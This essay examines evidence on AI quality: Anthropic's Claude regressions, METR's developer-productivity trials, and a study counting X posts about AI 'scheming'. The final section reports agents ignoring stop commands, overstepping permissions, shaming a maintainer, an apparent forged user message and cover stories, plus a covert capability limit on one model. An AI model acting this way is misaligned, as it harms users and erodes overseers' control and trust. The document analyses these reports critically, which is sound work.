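The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer documents. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests among servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. While the fault lasted, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This almost never happened to customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service.

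The wrong settings caused more obvious errors, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer.

The compiler bug was the hardest to find. Claude writes by calculating the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the most likely ones. To save time, some servers found the most likely tokens with an approximate method. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. Engineers had unknowingly hidden the bug in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

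Anthropic saw complaints in early August but could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating late in the month because the complaints persisted and became more frequent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with a routine change made that day.

### Why an average can hide the decline

Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. It later said that its evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that recovers from a mistake can still pass a test, but a user watching it work will see the mistake.

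The faults also affected some users more than others, because once the wrong server had handled one of a user's requests, it would probably handle the follow-ups too.

Suppose a million users each make 50 requests, and Claude normally succeeds at 80% of them. A fault then sends every request from 0.8% of users to the wrong servers, where Claude succeeds only 60% of the time. Overall success falls from 80% to 79.84%. A benchmark of 1,000 questions cannot detect such a small drop, because its score typically varies by more than a percentage point by chance. But the number of users who see at least 20 failures rises from about 900 to about 5,400. A steep rise in complaints can therefore be better evidence of this kind of fault than an average score.

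The complaints are still hard to interpret. About 900 of the 5,400 users have just been unlucky, and the company can't identify them from a message that says "Claude got worse". Real users also start harder projects or change how they work, so the company doesn't know exactly how many bad weeks to expect when nothing is wrong.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the commenter Mike Hearn, who objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. His objection was fair for the compiler bug, because a unit test could have compared the approximate method's results with exact ones, and a single serious mismatch would have exposed the fault without measuring an average. But the bug appeared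 only in certain configurations, so the test would have had to include one of them.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second decline came from Claude Code itself, the program that sends the model a user's requests along with instructions and the session history. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes, which also affected two related products. Customers whose own software called the models directly were unaffected.

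| Change | In effect (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent on most tasks at medium effort but much faster, and the company judged the gain in speed worth the loss of quality. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the higher default. Their complaints were useful evidence of what they valued, which a benchmark score could not show.

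The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session history so the model can refer to the reasons for its earlier edits. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, the model could lose reasoning from that task too. It kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

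The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

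The 3% figure applies to one evaluation and does not mean that users completed 3% fewer tasks. If engineers run enough evaluations, some will show a drop by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The limit cannot explain the March complaints, because Anthropic had not yet introduced it.

### Why staff could not reproduce the problems

A user who resumed an old session in early April could have had both the lower effort setting and the bug, while one who chose high effort and never took a long break from a session had neither. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

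Many employees were using a version of Claude Code made for testing new features rather than the public one. An experiment that ran only inside the company also made the bug that discarded reasoning harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested versions meant for customers.

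The bug got past human and AI code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appears only after a session has sat idle for an hour, so a test that runs each task without a break would never trigger it. Passing such a test is no evidence about whether the bug is present, however many tasks the test includes. Even after it began investigating, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

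This is the problem Reynolds described, where the tested system is not the one in use. Anthropic's 2025 promise to evaluate its live service may have helped it confirm quickly in 2026 that its servers were working properly. But the new faults were in the program between the servers and the user. Anthropic has since said more of its staff will use the exact public version, and that it will run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions.

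### General complaints and reproducible ones

General complaints led Anthropic to investigate in 2025, but *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs. For example, after finding the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug and removed the faulty code from that model too.

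Details in a complaint help rule out explanations. Almost any fault, or a run of bad luck, could lead someone to say that Claude seems less intelligent, but a Thai word in an English answer about tax law is very unlikely unless something has gone wrong in how the system chooses tokens. In April 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had found Claude Code sloppy for two weeks despite setting its effort to the maximum. The lower default effort setting cannot have caused that, but the discarded reasoning might have.

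A report can also give engineers access to evidence. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2026, one user sent the IDs of several sessions to Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. Posting as bcherny, he replied that he had read five transcripts and ruled out the default effort setting as the cause. On the turns where Claude had made things up, it had done no reasoning. Two people in the same discussion then tried a suggested change of settings. One reported a huge improvement but could not provide any session IDs for Anthropic to check, while the other still got poor results and supplied a new ID.

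Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the 2026 problems because people used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

### An analysis of 6,852 sessions

Some users measured the decline themselves. For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse 6,852 session files from four programming projects. Claude read 6.3 files for each edit in the week of 2 February, but only 1.7 by the week of 16 March. Nolan describes a widely shared analysis with the same finding, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, who called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The two accounts are so similar that an evaluator should not treat them as independent.

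The analysis is good evidence that Claude worked differently in these projects, because it counts recorded actions rather than relying on memory. Its explanation for the change is weaker. benvanik blamed Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users, which the company rolled out gradually in early March. Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that this changed only what users could see, not how much the model reasoned. benvanik's own figures support Cherny on the timing, since they show that the estimated length of Claude's reasoning had fallen by 67% before the hiding began.

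The analysis doesn't fit Anthropic's list of causes well either. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the default effort level was lowered. Cherny pointed to the 9 February release of Opus 4.6, which let the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic's later list of three changes does not include this one. It may have been a fourth cause of the complaints, or the new model may just have worked differently. The figures for March are even harder to interpret because the user was also running many more sessions at once.

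Another figure looks stronger than it is. benvanik wrote a program to catch Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, and it caught 173 cases after 8 March and none before. But benvanik added each phrase the program searched for after seeing Claude use it, and says the program had been unnecessary earlier, so the two counts can't be fairly compared. benvanik could have measured the change by searching the older session files for the same phrases.

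Anthropic's account does not mention the analysis, so there is little evidence that it helped engineers find a particular fault. But it prompted Cherny to give the dates of two changes, and other users could compare those dates with their own records. To find the cause, someone would have had to repeat the same tasks while changing one setting at a time.

### The theory of a secret downgrade

Many users thought that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude because the company was short of computing power. Nolan reports that some of Anthropic's competitors also made this allegation, and that outages and tighter usage limits made it seem plausible. Anthropic denied the allegation in both years.

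Outsiders cannot fully check that denial, but the faults fit the theory poorly. The bug that discarded reasoning also prevented Claude Code from reusing work it had already done, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A company trying to save computing power would have had no reason to introduce that bug.

benvanik's data also included a test of the theory. If Anthropic reduced reasoning when demand was high, Claude should have reasoned less during American working hours. After 8 March it reasoned about 18% less outside those hours. benvanik still concluded that reasoning depended on demand, because the lowest figures came in the early evening. A theory that can explain less reasoning at either time gains no support from these figures.

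Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort level, which saved computing power. But it announced the change in a message inside the program, and users could reverse it. Still, one user who replied to Cherny did not know about the new default until the quality of Claude's work collapsed, and lost about a day fixing the results.

Users were therefore right that Claude Code had got worse, and partly right that Anthropic had chosen to make it reason less. There is no good evidence that the company secretly replaced or weakened the models.

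The suspicion was not absurd, however. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was designed to give weaker help with building highly capable AI without telling users when it did so. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic had described this limit in the system card, the technical document it published with the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The limit covered one subject and a later model, so it is not evidence about the complaints in March. But an evaluator who hears a similar theory about a new model should read the model's documentation before dismissing it.

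### Complaints with no confirmed fault

Anthropic had received similar complaints in 2024 without finding a fault. In August of that year, many Reddit users agreed with a post saying that Claude had been "dumbed down". Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic as saying that its initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that it had not changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the system that ran it. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports that Anthropic had also denied a decline in April 2024, and that some users later said Claude had returned to normal. The article suggests that people come to expect too much as they get used to a model, and that the quality of answers varies naturally.

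Those explanations may be correct, but the early checks in 2025 and 2026 also found nothing, and the faults in those years were real. An initial investigation that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there is no fault. The statement that Anthropic had changed nothing is stronger evidence, because it rules out an update as the cause, though not a hardware failure or an existing bug. The 2024 complaints are easier to forget because a company is more likely to publish a long account when it finds a fault.

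OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in October 2025. It moved all its employees to the same setup as customers and improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that produced it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team did find several smaller problems, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

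The investigation missed at least one other fault. According to johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security change released on 1 October made Codex perform worse. The change was still in place when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. On 8 January 2026, johnzfitch sent OpenAI an explanation of the cause, steps to reproduce it and measurements of its effect, and a fix followed the next day.

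## Developers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial of AI programming tools with 16 experienced software developers. The developers believed the tools had saved them time, but the trial found that they worked more slowly with AI than without it. To judge the time saved, they had to estimate how long each job would have taken without AI, whereas the Claude users who correctly noticed a decline could compare new sessions with old ones.

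### The 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The researchers asked each developer to list real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, they could not pick easier ones for either condition.

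When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden, and the average task took two hours.

The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Time with AI allowed |
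|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measurement | 119 minutes (95% interval 102 to 139) |

Becker and colleagues calculated the measured effect with this equation:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the change in time is e^b − 1. The estimate of b was about 0.17, which gives a 19% increase in time. Including the forecast makes this estimate more precise, because the forecast predicts task time well. It also corrects for the fact that the coin flips happened to put slightly longer tasks in the AI group. Without that correction, the tasks with AI took 34% longer.

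The slowdown is not certain. Another method, which also accounted for chance variation in which developers took part, gave a somewhat wider interval. But even 102 minutes is far from the 80 that the developers believed. METR (2025) therefore treats "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

The developers timed their own work, so Becker and colleagues used screen recordings to check whether biased timekeeping explained the result. For the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' logs and 25% by the recordings. The developers knew how long their work had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI.

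### The explanations METR tested

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not decide about the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to establish any explanation firmly.

Three of the five supported explanations concern the projects. The developers already knew the code well and lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and old, averaging more than a million lines of code. Much of the knowledge needed to change them was not written down where the AI could read it. The fourth explanation is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output.

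The fifth is over-optimism. Developers did not have to use AI, so anyone who realised it was wasting time could have stopped. The mistaken belief that it was saving time may therefore have caused some of the slowdown.

The evidence suggested that neither cheating nor outdated models caused the slowdown. Cheating appeared in three of 54 recordings of tasks meant to be done without AI. An unfamiliar editor was also an unlikely cause, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI.

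Inexperience with Cursor was harder to rule out. The only developer who initially reported more than 50 hours of experience with it worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might help. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours. This developer had worked more slowly with AI, and including their tasks reduced the apparent gain from experience to about zero.

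Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Their continued use is evidence that they valued the tool, but people may also keep using a tool because it makes work more pleasant, even if it doesn't make the work faster.

### Comparing with work that never happened

A developer who says that AI saved 20% of the time on a task is comparing how long the task took, which the developer observed, with an estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. One participant, for example, was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes) for the first time and said the task would have taken three more hours without AI. That may be right, but nobody did the task without AI to check. Becker and colleagues cite the comment as a sign that AI helps more with unfamiliar work, but it depends on the same kind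 of imagined comparison that proved inaccurate in the trial as a whole.

The developers completed other tasks without AI, but tasks vary so much in length that no developer could have detected the slowdown from their own work. Suppose a developer completed eight tasks with AI and seven without, timed them all perfectly and found the trial's average slowdown of 19%. Judging by the scatter in the trial's data, the 95% interval for that developer would run from roughly 36% less time with AI to 120% more. METR needed the combined records of all 16 developers to narrow the interval.

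When developers say that AI speeds up their work, they are comparing their speed with how fast they would have worked without it, which they didn't observe. Their reports therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose 90% of developers say that AI speeds them up when it does, and 80% say so when it doesn't. One report of a speedup then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, and ten independent reports have a combined ratio of only about 3.2. Ten reports are even weaker evidence if the developers share a reason for their mistake, such as feeling faster because they type less.

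Suppose a developer reports that an AI tool deleted a file. The developer saw the file yesterday and can see today that it is gone, and a colleague can confirm this from a backup. The developer may be wrong about what deleted it, much as many drivers were wrong about what made their cars surge, but can tell that the file is missing without imagining anything. Reports about the pharmacy's chatbot differ in the same way. A transcript and the correct dose are enough to check "It told a customer to take ten times the dose", but checking "it saves us an hour a day" requires a record of similar days without the chatbot.

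The developers' judgments were still useful. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take were moderately accurate, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the one-third of tasks for which they forecast the largest savings. An evaluator could therefore learn more by asking developers which tasks AI helps with most than by asking how much time it saves.

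### Gains the trial could have missed

The trial took place in an unusually hard setting for AI, so developers elsewhere may have been right about their gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers had to write a basic web server as quickly as possible, and those with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. That task was small and self-contained, and the AI's training data probably included similar code. Becker and colleagues accept that AI may substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Even in their trial, a quarter of the developers appeared to work faster with AI, though the figures for individuals are very uncertain.

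*modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how far the study's result might extend to other settings. One trial cannot show how much results vary between trials, so the post uses the variation found in collections of medical and economic experiments. It puts the probability that early-2025 AI tools slowed developers on average at 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions. With the economic data, the average effect plausibly ranges from 55% less time to 193% more. Most of the width of that range comes from the borrowed variation, and AI trials may vary more or less than economic ones. Still, the analysis shows that one trial in one setting provides little evidence about programmers in general.

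A developer can also accurately report writing code much faster even if the employer doesn't finish proportionally more work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, their engineers added 30% more lines of code. The number of work items the firms finished did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the extra code and sent more of it back for revision.

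### What happened when METR repeated the experiment

The 2025 slowdown applies to tools from early 2025, which were much less capable than today's. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the estimates changed, but say the new data are unreliable.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
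|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but the larger problem is that the experiment left out some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

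Suppose, for example, that AI cuts the time needed for 70% of a developer's tasks by 4% and for the other 30% by 60%, and that all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The overall saving is about 21%, but METR will measure 4% if the developer keeps the tasks with the 60% saving out of the experiment.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the true speed-up. This conclusion relies partly on developers' own beliefs about which tasks AI helps with, but those are the beliefs that held up best in the first trial. The size of the bias is much harder to determine. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for missing tasks and developers, which raises the overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%, but its author chose the assumptions to favour large gains.

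METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task, so participants could not hold back tasks they disliked. But the pilot covers only one task, and because it compares two AI models, it doesn't measure how much faster either one is than working without AI.

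In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic as a whole was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Outsiders cannot easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Together with the newer experiments, the estimate makes it likely that current tools speed up work, but it doesn't show how much time a typical developer saves.

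### Self-estimates since the trial

Developers now report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

Developers can sincerely give either a high or a low estimate of how much AI speeds up their work, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. METR therefore distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in value. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on ordinary work, which AI doesn't speed up, and 10 hours using AI to build data displays that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 130 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully claim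 to be more than three times as fast. But if the displays are only as useful as 14 hours of ordinary work, the week's output is 10% more valuable than 40 hours of ordinary work.

Some of the answers appear exaggerated. Seven respondents said in at least two answers that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusually interested in AI.

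Nobody knows whether developers still overestimate the speed-up by as much as they did in 2025. METR knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that has compared estimates with measurements for the same people and the same work.

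## Users' posts about AI systems deceiving them

A developer can see that an AI agent has deleted a file, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent was hiding something when it reported that the file was safe. Users of the social network X have posted many screenshots that they think show an AI system deceiving or defying them. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, have used those posts to count incidents.

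*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counted 698 "scheming-related" incidents in five months. AI researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users did not intend. The paper's category is broader and covers incidents in which a system either concealed something or acted against someone's intentions, so an agent that openly deletes the wrong folder can qualify.

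### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues wanted evidence from ordinary use because laboratory tests of scheming often rely on artificial scenarios. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, they collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
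| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

A cheap language model screened the posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. Its instructions were to give 0 to any post without a transcript, to choose the lower score when uncertain, and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. A score of 5 means the evidence is clear and an ordinary error is the less plausible explanation, though the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source questionable.

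One event can produce many posts. An agent called OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated commands to stop, and 112 of the 895 posts were about that event. To avoid counting it 112 times, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that mentioned the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days. Finally, they reviewed every group of three or more posts. They call this step "manual" but list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for it, so an AI model apparently helped.

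The review corrected some mistakes, such as merging six unrelated cases in which Claude had deleted data, but it introduced others. It split five posts about Replit, a programming tool, into five incidents, although two were later reports of events already on the list and another was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. One of the events, the deletion of a company's database, was apparently in the news in July 2025, three months before the collection began. These errors hardly change the total, but they show that the researchers dated incidents by when they were posted, so old events can look new, as they did in the Toyota complaints.

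Nine widely discussed events account for 161 of the 895 posts, which leaves 734 posts for the other 689 incidents. Most of the reports therefore seem to describe separate events, including the scattered failures that Dai and colleagues feared social media would hide. But more than 90% of the incidents appear in only one post, so most have no second witness.

### How well the scores were checked

Two expert reviewers scored 52 posts so that the researchers could compare people with language models. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

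kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two sets of scores) / (average squared difference after shuffling one set)

The two reviewers' kappa was 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. The researchers then tested nine language models against the reviewers' consensus, running each model three times. Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.77.

This suggests that Opus 4.6 judges posts about as well as an expert, not better. The consensus was usually the average of the two reviewers' scores, and averaging cancels some of each person's mistakes. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a third reviewer as good as the first two would agree with their average at about 0.76, close to the model's result. Even this comparison may overstate the model's ability, because the researchers chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts.

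The test also provides little evidence of how many of the 895 posts deserved their scores. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only about 1 in 205 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave 5 or more to one in 500 of the posts that deserved a lower score, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes. A test of 52 posts could easily miss an error that rare.

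The total also depends heavily on the minimum score the researchers chose, which was 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30.

Since each score is several times as common as the one above it, there are probably more 4s than 5s, so random scoring errors would push more posts above the cutoff than below it. The instruction to choose the lower score has the opposite effect, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger. Experts could find out by scoring a random sample of the 895 posts, mixed with posts that scored 3 or 4, without seeing the model's scores.

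Other incident trackers need similar checks. MIT's AI Incident Tracker relies on language models to classify its reports, so a pilot compared eight such models with two expert reviewers (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026).

### The agent that shamed a software maintainer

The one incident that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to the library's code, and Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice".

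This event is much better documented than a typical incident. The blog post was public, Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later shared the agent's standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such an attack. An evaluator could therefore check the event without relying on a stranger's screenshot. The cause of the attack is less certain, because the owner had an obvious reason to show that nobody had ordered it.

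The case is also an odd example of scheming, since the agent published its attack for anyone to read. According to some of the posts, the agent resubmitted its code under a different persona, which is a better sign of concealment.

### Faked screenshots, errors and confessions

Screenshots are easy to fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had Opus 4.6 rate jokes, scams and promotional posts lower and judge whether the evidence was plausible, but a competent fake will look plausible. They consider links to shared conversations more reliable because users cannot doctor them. But those links do not cover agents that work outside a chat window, and these agents can do the most damage. They acknowledge that some fakes may remain and compare their data with Yellow Card reports, which are also unverified.

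A genuine screenshot can still mislead people about intent. In one incident, Claude wrote a message that seemed to come from the user: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy". Claude then deployed the user's website, deleting files in the process, and later said the user had sent the message. It looks as if Claude forged the message and then lied about it.

Language models predict text, so a model that fails to stop at the end of its turn can go on to write the user's reply. When it later rereads the conversation, it will take that reply for the user's and say the user wrote it. Deception and this error would produce nearly the same screenshot, so the screenshot is almost no evidence for one over the other. A raw log of the model's output might separate them. Either way, Claude changed a live website without permission, and the developer needs to fix that.

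Many of the posts include a confession. For example, one AI system admitted to inventing the results of financial tests "to sound authoritative", and another admitted to recommending a design because the design kept it in control. These confessions are weaker evidence than a person's usually is, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may confess to whatever they accuse it of. If a model confessed in 80% of cases when it had deceived someone and in 70% when it had merely made a mistake, a confession would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.14 in favor of deception.

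The reasoning a model writes before it answers is somewhat better evidence, because the model produces it before anyone accuses it. In one incident, Gemini's reasoning appeared to plan a cover story for how it knew about a user's earlier work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced an answer, and they trust recorded actions more. When OpenAI's Codex wrote a file to disk in a mode that was supposed to prevent it, the file was evidence that the restriction had failed.

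### The fivefold rise

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise far too large to be due to chance. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More talk about AI therefore does not seem to explain the whole increase.

But the number of posts does not measure how much people used agents. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released more capable models before the study ended. These releases would increase N, the number of uses, in the earlier formula for expected reports, N(pt + (1 − p)f). If people ran three times as many agent sessions and were 1.6 times as likely to post about a failure they met, true reports would rise 4.8-fold with no change in the failure rate p.

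Post counts may not reflect changes in how people use AI. Someone who used to ask a chatbot questions and now lets an agent edit files may post about AI just as often as before, but could lose much more when the system ignores an instruction.

The estimated growth in incidents depends heavily on what the researchers control for. Using a regression, they estimated that incidents grew by about 47% a month. When they controlled for the number of posts, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, or about 27% a month. Controlling for the number of agent sessions might remove much of the remaining growth, but only the companies have that number.

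Publicity may have contributed too. The matplotlib story spread between 12 and 15 February, early in the final period. The researchers removed repeated accounts of the same event, but they could not remove posts by people whom the story had prompted to report other incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the rise, and that they lack the denominator needed to estimate how readily models scheme.

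### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre now runs the Loss of Control Observatory, a continuing project funded by AISI. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, and its total had reached 1,664 by 9 August, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The daily averages are below, with the study's figures for comparison.

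| Period | Incidents per day |
|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 10.0 |
| Peak in March 2026 | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 11.3 |

News reports emphasised that incidents had nearly doubled between June and July. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, said the Observatory had highlighted "worsening deception and misalignment". But June's average was about half the March peak, and the August figure was 8% above that peak. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month from March, July would have had about 49 a day.

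The counts halved in the spring and then doubled in a month. Changes in how much people used agents and how often they posted about them seem at least as likely an explanation as changes in the models' tendency to scheme. The Observatory says that its statistics depend on both usage and posting, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026).

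The Observatory also says that a growing share of incidents is severe, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). This share is more informative than the total, because more use alone would raise minor and severe incidents together. But the Observatory bases severity on the degree of deception or misalignment, which is hardest to judge from a screenshot. Users may also be giving agents harder work and wider access, which could raise the share of severe incidents.

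Most of the 2026 incidents came from software developers using AI at work. Developers are good witnesses to some failures because they know what they told the agent to do and can inspect the files afterwards. But the pharmacy's customers have no files to inspect, and companies may forbid their staff to post transcripts. The counts therefore provide little evidence about health care or other fields where few people post transcripts on X. They would also be a poor way to rank models, since people will report more incidents for a model popular with programmers on X.

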